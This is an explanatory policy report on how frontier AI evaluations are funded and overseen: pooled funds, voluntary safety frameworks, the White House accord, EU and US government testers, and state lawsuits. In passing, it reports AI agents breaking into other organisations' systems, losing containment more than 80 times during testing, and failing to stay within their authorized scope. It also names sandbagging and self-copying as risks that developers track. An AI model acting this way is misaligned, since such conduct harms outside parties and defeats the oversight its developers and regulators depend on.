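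Accenture is a large company with many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic more easily than a small firm could. Its reputation would also suffer if someone showed that it had hidden a serious problem. Anthropic says it chose to pay directly because the work was urgent and no settled funding system existed. It says the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

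The third case involves a benchmark, a standard set of problems for comparing models. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch did not disclose this until December, around the time OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems said they had not known about OpenAI's role.

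OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on them, and that Epoch was withholding a separate set of problems from the company to check the results. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the arrangement earlier, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

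Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10%. The public model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, and OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different selection of problems, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the answers. But readers of the original announcement couldn't properly judge OpenAI's score because they didn't know that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of it.

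Each of these arrangements needs a different remedy. Earlier disclosure would have solved much of the FrontierMath problem, since the mathematicians could have decided whether to take part and readers could have treated the score with more caution. Disclosure helps less with Accenture, because readers already know about the partnership, which still gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient. METR has avoided the direct financial conflict, but it depends on donors for money and on developers for access.

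### How a pooled fund would work

In a pooled fund, companies pay for evaluations without choosing who does them. In July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed such a fund, the AI Assessment Fund, in Tech Policy Press. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the first members together, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. An evaluator that worked with a single developer would have to stop working with that developer after a set period.

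Kalkar and colleagues published a more detailed plan in November 2026. They want a law to make payment compulsory, because a voluntary fund fails if companies stop contributing. Frontier developers would pay first, and companies that use AI in their own products or services would join as the system grew. Each company's fee would depend on its size and the amount of work its evaluation was likely to take, based on factors such as how often its models change and how much access the tests require. Companies would pay in advance, so they could not withhold payment after an unwelcome finding.

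A fund administrator would collect the money. It would operate under the public or independent body that decides which evaluators qualify, but have its own management. Neither the companies nor the evaluators could help govern it. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, and an outside auditor would check its accounts every year.

Evaluators would bid for work by submitting an evaluation plan. A committee whose members serve fixed terms and follow conflict-of-interest rules would first check each bidder's methods, expertise, staff and security. It would compare prices only among the bidders that passed. If several qualified, the committee could rotate the work among them or hold a competition. A developer could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but it could not choose the replacement.

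The administrator would pay in stages, for example when the evaluator finished collecting data, delivered evidence that others could inspect, and submitted the final report. To be paid, an evaluator would have to use certified staff and follow its plan, or explain any changes. The administrator would not need to see the findings. An evaluator would not earn more for a favorable report or for finding more failures.

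Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents. Neither the companies that paid nor the original evaluator could block this work. In the calculation above, third-party assignment removes the cost of honesty, and repeated tests raise the expected cost of leniency. The plan includes two of the four changes that the researchers made in Gujarat: payment from a central pool and repeated measurements. A committee would assign evaluators instead of assigning them at random, and there would be no bonus for accuracy.

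Paying evaluators to follow a plan suits routine tests better than investigations, which can grow beyond what was planned, as METR's work on the Hugging Face break-in did. An administrator would need a quick way to approve extra time and money, or evaluators would have a reason to stop when the budget ran out.

### Lessons from three existing bodies

Kalkar and colleagues draw on several funding systems in other fields. Three of them solve different parts of the problem.

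| Body | Who pays | What happens if payers stop | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), United States | Public companies and securities dealers, through compulsory fees | They face legal action | Its staff, who inspect auditing firms |
| Health Effects Institute (HEI), which studies air pollution | The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers | The institute loses part of its budget | Researchers, with separate committees to oversee and review their projects |
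| Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions on posts | Meta, through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million | The board can spend what is already in the trust | Board members with contracts from the trust |

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) shows that a law can make a whole industry pay for oversight. But the PCAOB oversees auditors without assigning them to companies, and public companies still choose and pay the firms that check their accounts. It is therefore a precedent for collecting the money, but not for assigning evaluators, which is the most important part of the AI proposal.

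The Health Effects Institute (HEI) is a better model for producing trustworthy research on a disputed question. Industry and government both fund it, and each has an interest in watching for bias toward the other. Its committees judge projects without the sponsors' involvement. In 2000 it published a reanalysis that confirmed the main findings of two major studies linking fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. Those findings supported regulations that many companies opposed. However, the HEI usually has years for such work, while an AI evaluator may have weeks before a developer releases a model.

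Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust and can't take back money it has already paid in. It also can't dismiss a board member without the trustees' consent. But the trust needs occasional further payments from Meta, so the board's long-term survival still depends on the company. A developer could set up a similar trust for its evaluators without waiting for a law. Anthropic's new fund would not have this protection as planned, because the company would own it outright.

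### Objections to a pooled fund

The direct cost is the weakest objection for the largest developers. The 2025 proposal would cost each of them at most about $50 million, while Anthropic expects to put an average of at least $200 million a year into its work with Accenture. The burden could be heavier for a small company that uses AI in a sensitive field, such as education, and has to pay for an evaluation of each product. Sliding fees would help, but someone would still have to cover the difference. A fund would also need staff to handle bids, appeals, security and financial checks, and every stage could delay a release or the correction of a dangerous fault.

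Political control is a more serious concern. Whoever appoints the administrator or approves its budget can influence which risks evaluators study. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, removed the board's chair in 2021, and his successor resigned in 2025 at the request of the commission's new head. A government in conflict with a developer, as the Trump administration was with Anthropic, could use a fund to order repeated investigations of that company. It could also withhold money from the fund to protect a company it favored.

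Fixed terms and published rules for assigning work would make such interference more difficult and easier to notice, but a legislature could still change the rules. Companies could also gain influence when the law came up for renewal. Kalkar and colleagues cite as a model for AI the fees that drug companies pay toward the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products. Congress renews that system every five years, after the agency negotiates its review targets with the industry.

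The people who design or run a fund may have interests of their own. Kalkar and her three co-authors all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and their plan would give their field a large, steady income. This is a reason for people outside the field to check the plan's proposed costs and scope, though it doesn't make the plan wrong.

An evaluator that refuses company money still has other financial interests. Donors who give to AI safety often do so because they believe AI could cause a catastrophe. An evaluator that relied on them might fear losing support if it reported that a model posed little risk, which would give it a financial reason to exaggerate. METR's stated mission includes helping the world "avoid catastrophic mistakes", and critics can reasonably ask whether an organization with that purpose would publish reassuring results as quickly as alarming ones. METR does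 examine reassuring claims, and it publicly reviewed Anthropic's claim that one of Anthropic's models posed very little risk of automating research, but a few reports aren't enough to answer the question.

Donors' convictions also affect which subjects get any money. A donor worried about losing control of AI may pay for tests of deception but not for a study of unfair hiring tools. A compulsory fund could spread its money more widely, but officials would decide which risks deserved it. Kalkar and colleagues would leave that choice to lawmakers and let evaluators test only for the risks the law names. This gives the choice democratic backing, but it could leave nobody with the money to look for dangers that lawmakers had not yet thought of. Philanthropy would still be useful for finding those dangers, because a donor can fund research on an unpopular question without first persuading a legislature.

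## Voluntary oversight by the industry and its record

Much of the testing and outside access described so far exists because developers promised it, not because a law requires it. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they identify, measure and reduce catastrophic risks from their models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy are examples. In September 2026, six companies made a joint promise at the White House.

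### Four steps and who can change them

A safety framework commits a company to setting a danger threshold, testing whether its models have reached it, applying safeguards if they have, and reporting the result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve frameworks. The examples in the table come from that paper.

| Step | Example | Who can change it |
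|---|---|---|
| Threshold | OpenAI: AI speeds up AI research so much that, for several months, progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | The company; at Anthropic, the board approves changes to the policy |
| Test | Naver: every three months, or when performance rises sixfold | The company, which usually chooses the tests and their timing |
| Safeguards | Google DeepMind: a list of measures it "may include" | Company leaders; at OpenAI, the board can reverse their decision |
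| Report | Anthropic: summaries for the public, government bodies and staff | The company, which decides how much detail to publish |

A company can change its threshold after it has built the model. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, released in August 2025, left them out. xAI's Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of hacking ability.

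Some laws now refer to companies' safety frameworks. Companies that sign the EU's code for general-purpose models must give the AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines also give companies a reason to commit to less in their frameworks, since a vague promise is harder to violate than a precise one.

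### The White House accord

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker NVIDIA. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of oversight that each company should set up:

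- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and ensures that the company fixes any problems

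The accord's commitments fit on one page and leave most details to the companies. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that it does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), warns that these meetings could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

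None of the four layers requires a company to publish anything. The auditor reports to the board committee, so the public may never learn the findings. The accord also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and the text says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the measures into law.

An auditor under the accord checks whether a company's controls work as intended, a narrower task than the one Brundage and colleagues propose. They want auditors to assess the whole company, state how much confidence their conclusions deserve, and keep checking as systems change. They add that audits benefit from strong whistleblower protection, detailed transparency rules and clear liability for harm, none of which are included in the accord's four layers.

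The signatories met administration officials on December 3 and agreed on their first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, 2026, they are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for their internal controls. They committed to having minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, but said only that they would "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

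It is too early to say whether the companies will meet these deadlines. Anthropic and OpenAI already have agreements with outside evaluators that might count toward the accord's third layer. But the accord sets no minimum for access, scope or independence, so each company can decide whether its own arrangement is good enough.

### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues at the research organization SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% on one where it meets the highest standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". After the initial scoring, two more researchers reviewed all the scores for consistency.

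Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers deliberately chose a demanding benchmark, so low scores were likely. But they calculated that a company adopting the best existing promise on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

The gap was largest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who checks the results. The median score was 20%, but a company that copied the best promises would score 75%. Eight of the twelve companies had no executive in charge of risk, although companies in other industries have had such officers for years. Defenders of the frameworks often say that the science of AI risk is too young for firm commitments, which may explain why no company sets a measurable limit on how often jailbreaks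 may succeed, but not why so many lacked a risk executive.

The table shows the scores of the companies that later signed the accord. The last two columns correspond roughly to the accord's internal checking team and board committee.

| Company | Overall | Risk governance | Internal audit | Board risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 0% | 90% |
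| Meta | 21% | 15% | 0% | 10% or less |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 10% | 10% or less |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% | 10% or less |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 0% | 10% or less |

On external audits, Anthropic scored 75% for promising a third-party review about once a year, although the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures. OpenAI scored 50%, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 10% each. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. Most signatories would therefore have to do more than they had promised in their frameworks in order to carry out the accord.

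These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company can score high by making detailed promises that it then breaks, or score low because its policy is vague, even if its staff are careful. A company can also get credit for a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, which is a reason to treat that result with caution.

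### Promises kept and broken

Twelve companies published the frameworks they had promised in Seoul, some of them late. Stelling and colleagues list six that had promised a framework but not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek never promised one. Publishing a framework doesn't guarantee that a company follows it. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card.

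AI companies had already made other promises to the White House before the accord. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments, which seven companies signed in July and another eight companies signed in September. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) groups them into three duties: making products safe before release, securing the models, and earning public trust. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues.

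The July 2023 version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than the best the industry had at the time. Read literally, this allowed a company to release a model that only matched its competitors' models without testing it. This makes it harder to prove that a company broke the commitments, because it can say the model was never covered.

Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They also report that outsiders have rarely checked whether developers follow their safety frameworks, because most frameworks are new, companies disclose little and no standard audit exists. Outsiders can confirm that a company has published a document much more easily than they can find out whether it did the work the document describes, as OpenAI's unfulfilled promise of computing power for safety research showed.

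### Two decisions under competition

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, in force since February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

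In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

The argument for Anthropic's change is that if a careful company stops alone, it falls behind while less careful rivals carry on, and the danger remains. Its old policy already made some allowance for this. If a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its requirements, on the grounds that it would add little risk. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause.

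But every company can reason this way, and Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. In a close race no company has such a lead, so Anthropic would not have to pause under this condition just when the pressure to cut corners was greatest.

OpenAI's decision shows that a company can hold back a product without a law forcing it to, even while its rivals keep releasing theirs. But the decision also served OpenAI's commercial interest. A business doesn't want an AI agent that goes beyond what it was told to do, and another incident like the Hugging Face break-in would have harmed OpenAI. The company also still had GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun to release earlier that month. A better test of restraint would be a model that works exactly as customers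 want but puts other people at risk, for example by making it easier to build a biological weapon.

Anthropic needed no one's permission to drop a pledge that outsiders had relied on. OpenAI needed no one's permission to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, and it can release the model later if its leaders conclude that it is safe enough.

### The case for industry-led oversight

Developers understand their models better than any legislature does, and they can act on a new problem within weeks. The companies signed the accord, which addresses models that enter other systems without permission, about two months after the Hugging Face incident became public. The duties the EU imposes on high-risk uses, by contrast, will start at least a year late.

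Companies can also revise their own rules as the technology changes. OpenAI's framework, for example, tracks separate dangers within AI autonomy, including sandbagging and models that copy themselves. A law that listed the dangers known in 2023 might have missed some of these.

Voluntary practices can also make laws easier to pass. Once one company has hired an outside auditor, its rivals can't easily claim that doing so is impossible. SB 53 and the EU's code build on frameworks that developers had already started to write.

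However, the freedom to change rules quickly also lets companies weaken them, and Stelling and colleagues found that some frameworks had become weaker without a clear explanation. Despite the companies' expertise, almost none of the twelve frameworks describes a way to look for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better for improving a company's own risk management than for helping outsiders hold it to account.

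### The case against it

Under voluntary oversight, the company that profits from a release also decides whether the risk is acceptable. In Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says companies are unlikely to address the new risks unless their incentives change.

Only six companies signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon, which have their own safety frameworks, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. Careful companies spend money and time on testing, while a company that signs nothing can release its model sooner. Customers can't see most of the difference, so they can't easily reward the careful companies.

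A company that breaks a voluntary promise may lose some trust, but nobody can fine it or stop a release unless a law such as SB 53 also applies. It loses trust only if somebody finds out, so the lack of a requirement to publish auditors' findings may be a bigger flaw in the accord than the lack of fines. If the findings were public, journalists, customers and investors could at least react to them.

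### Testing the regulatory capture argument

Regulatory capture means that a regulator or its rules come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Critics of industry-led oversight fear that companies will use their money and expertise to shape any laws that replace it. Lobbying alone doesn't prove capture, because trade unions and safety campaigners lobby too. The evidence for capture is stronger if a company gets a rule that benefits it and leaves the public less protected than a realistic alternative would.

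According to Mother Jones, Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. It has also spent at least $90,000 in the past year promoting policies favorable to data centers in California. On October 16, Politico reported that Anthropic had been privately showing members of Congress a draft bill on frontier AI.

The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the framework behind the bill covers only developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Outside evaluators would review these companies and have 72 hours to report any imminent danger of a kind listed in the bill. CNA's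 *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would still have an interest in being hired again.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, D.C.

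Critics think these terms would benefit Anthropic in several ways. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Before blocking a model, a judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer and its users, but wouldn't have to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thinks the bill would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

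In June, Anthropic wrote that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". The company can argue that its bill would be that law, but this is consistent with its June position only if the bill is strong. Critics think it is weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives.

Some of these terms have another explanation. The Trump administration had tried to punish Anthropic over its Pentagon contract. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Washington also forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Anthropic therefore has good reason to want a judge to approve any order against it, and courts can also protect the public from a vindictive government. But this doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves or why federal officials should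 be unable to set standards for them.

The bill would exempt small developers, so it also doesn't fit the usual story of capture, in which large companies ask for rules that small competitors can't afford to follow. Congress has not adopted the draft, so although it is good evidence that a developer tried to shape the law in its favor, it doesn't show that the attempt worked.

The accord may carry a greater risk of capture. The signatories will write the safety standards together, and the government may later turn the accord's measures into law. The companies' standards could then become the legal minimum before anyone else has had a say in them. But the companies' influence would be hard to measure, because Trump already opposed new AI rules and, even without lobbying, might have preferred self-policing.

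Defenders of the companies reply that lawmakers need their technical advice, and the draft bill partly supports this. Hashim, who strongly criticizes the bill, thinks it improves on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. Developers know things about these subjects that few legislators do. Some companies have also asked for binding rules. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety rules. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's bill "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other frontier developers had, although he too considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

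Lawmakers can take a company's advice without accepting its whole proposal, but other experts need to see the text to find the parts that mainly serve the company. Anthropic had circulated its draft bill privately. The draft leaked, and Gold (2026) describes a backlash in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, then said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

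## Government bodies that test and investigate AI

Governments can test models themselves instead of relying on evaluators that developers choose. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already do so, and the European Commission's AI Office is preparing to. Of the three, only the AI Office has the legal power to require a developer to provide a model and respond to the findings.

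| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI (US) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of a government department; no law of its own | Part of the Commerce Department; no law of its own | The AI Act |
| Access to unreleased models | With the developer's consent | With the developer's consent, under signed agreements | Disputed; the Act mainly covers models on the market |
| Money and staff | About $80 million a year | $10 million a year; no permanent director | About 100 staff planned in 2024; 38 more added in 2026 |
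| Publication | Publishes some results | Has stopped publishing its research | Has named few of the companies it has questioned |
| Power to act on a finding | Advice only | Advice only | Orders, withdrawal of a model, fines |

### The UK AI Security Institute

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's. The UK institute's budget would therefore be roughly $80 million.

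This money pays for staff and computing power but doesn't give the institute a right to see unreleased models. The institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024 and shared the results with the US government, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. No UK law required Anthropic to cooperate.

If a developer refused, the institute could still test the model after release, but the results would come too late to affect the decision to release it.

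### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It now has several powers, which it exercises through the AI Office:

- **Alerts:** A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level.
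- **Requests for information:** Under Article 91, the Commission can require a provider to hand over documents and other information that show whether it complies with the Act.
- **Evaluations:** If that information is insufficient, or if a model may pose a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access to the model's source code.
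- **Orders:** Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.
- **Fines:** Under Article 101, a provider can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access for an evaluation is one of the grounds.

A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, less than half the maximum for a banned practice.

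The Commission can appoint experts, and an outside evaluator it appointed would have access by law, without needing the developer's invitation. Regulators can also interview employees during investigations, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, by comparison, restricts which employees Apollo can talk to.

### What the Commission has done so far

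The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the Commission asked developers about security, independent evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

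A request is a preliminary step and doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was still reviewing replies in October and that the scientific panel has 60 members.

The European Commission doesn't want to depend only on what companies tell it. In September it was building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until those facilities are ready, the AI Office may have to rely on outside experts for demanding tests, even though it has the legal power to run them itself.

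The requests also raised doubts about whether the Act covers models still being tested. Some lawyers say it applies only to models on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. On this reading, the Commission could act after an escape but might have no power to inspect the weak containment that allowed it.

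Developers have told the Commission about some incidents without a formal request. OpenAI and Anthropic both told it about their models' break-ins before disclosing the break-ins publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission still had to rely on the companies' accounts.

### CAISI and its testing agreements

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

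In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One of its new tasks, quoted in Oduro's *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable* (2025), is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The center therefore has to defend American companies' interests abroad as well as test their models.

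On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs, so all five companies now had agreements with the center. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities.

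This is better access than most outside evaluators get. But the number of evaluations doesn't show how thorough they were or whether a developer changed or delayed a model because of them.

### The June 2026 order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump set up a separate process for models with advanced hacking abilities. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) puts the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, in charge of using a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

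A developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together. The order rules out using this process to require a license or approval for new models.

Thirty days is much longer than the four business days SecureBio had to test OpenAI's Astra. But the NSA's threshold covers only hacking, so a model could give dangerous help with biology without qualifying for the review. The order doesn't mention CAISI or its agreements, and CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has only a consulting role.

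The White House said on August 3 that it had finalized the framework for this process, but it did not publish the document, the measures it would use or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

Publishing a classified test could help developers train for it and show attackers which methods work, but secrecy makes errors harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the process. These centers have secure facilities and don't depend on developers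 for money, though involving them would take extra time.

The government has also acted outside this voluntary process. In June, it kept Anthropic's most advanced models from customers through a compulsory suspension, despite having ruled out a licensing system. The Congressional Research Service contrasts the suspension with the order's approach.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In October 2026 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, not to test AI systems. According to Crowell & Moring, it has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities, so the report is due around the start of February 2027.

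The four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, federal personnel director Scott Kupor and the Pentagon's Emil Michael. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Michael, a senior official in the government's dispute with Anthropic, wrote the memo that justified labeling the company a supply chain risk. He is also helping to shape policy for all AI developers.

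CAISI also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office.

### Investigations by the FTC and the states

Agencies that don't test models can still investigate after something goes wrong. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, can demand documents and sue over unfair or deceptive practices. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30, 2026, that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Ferguson's two roles may conflict, because his agency is investigating companies that the Super Intelligence Force is supposed to help succeed.

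State attorneys general have their own powers to act against AI companies. Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harmed users, according to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office). After the Hugging Face break-in, a coalition of attorneys general also demanded answers from OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General) describes the model involved as one that OpenAI had "released", although OpenAI was still testing it internally. That difference could matter in court, because some laws apply only to products on the market.

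On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its internal testing. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, Bonta claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission. He also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people.

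Bonta argues the attack was foreseeable. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office says OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If a court accepts the nuisance claim, developers could be liable for how they test models they never release.

The complaint says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these cases itself, and they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The cases still cover much more than METR's investigation did.

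California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, though the court might count violations differently. A binding order on how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company much more than a penalty of that size.

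OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. In a statement reported in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), it said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic's models have also broken into other companies' systems, which supports part of OpenAI's reply, but OpenAI could still have been negligent even if the problem is common. No court had ruled on the claims when the Associated Press reported the lawsuit.

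### What public testers can do that others can't

A government can give its testers a legal right to information, as the EU has done. The European Commission can set its own questions and fine a provider that gives misleading answers. By contrast, METR could investigate the Hugging Face incident only because OpenAI agreed, and OpenAI chose the questions.

Government testers may also know secrets that private evaluators don't, such as the weaknesses of a military network. Knowing these makes it easier to judge whether a model would help somebody attack the network. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. That is a good argument for government tests of whether AI can help with hacking and weapons, but it doesn't apply to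 most research on misinformation or unfair hiring tools.

Public testers don't depend on fees from the developers they examine, so they don't lose a client if they publish an unfavorable report. They can still have other ties to developers. OpenAI has contributed to the UK institute's research grants, though that money doesn't pay for evaluations. Governments also buy AI. The NSA, which decides which models the June order covers, reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos, so it may value the same hacking abilities it has to assess as risks.

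### Pay, politics and dependence on consent

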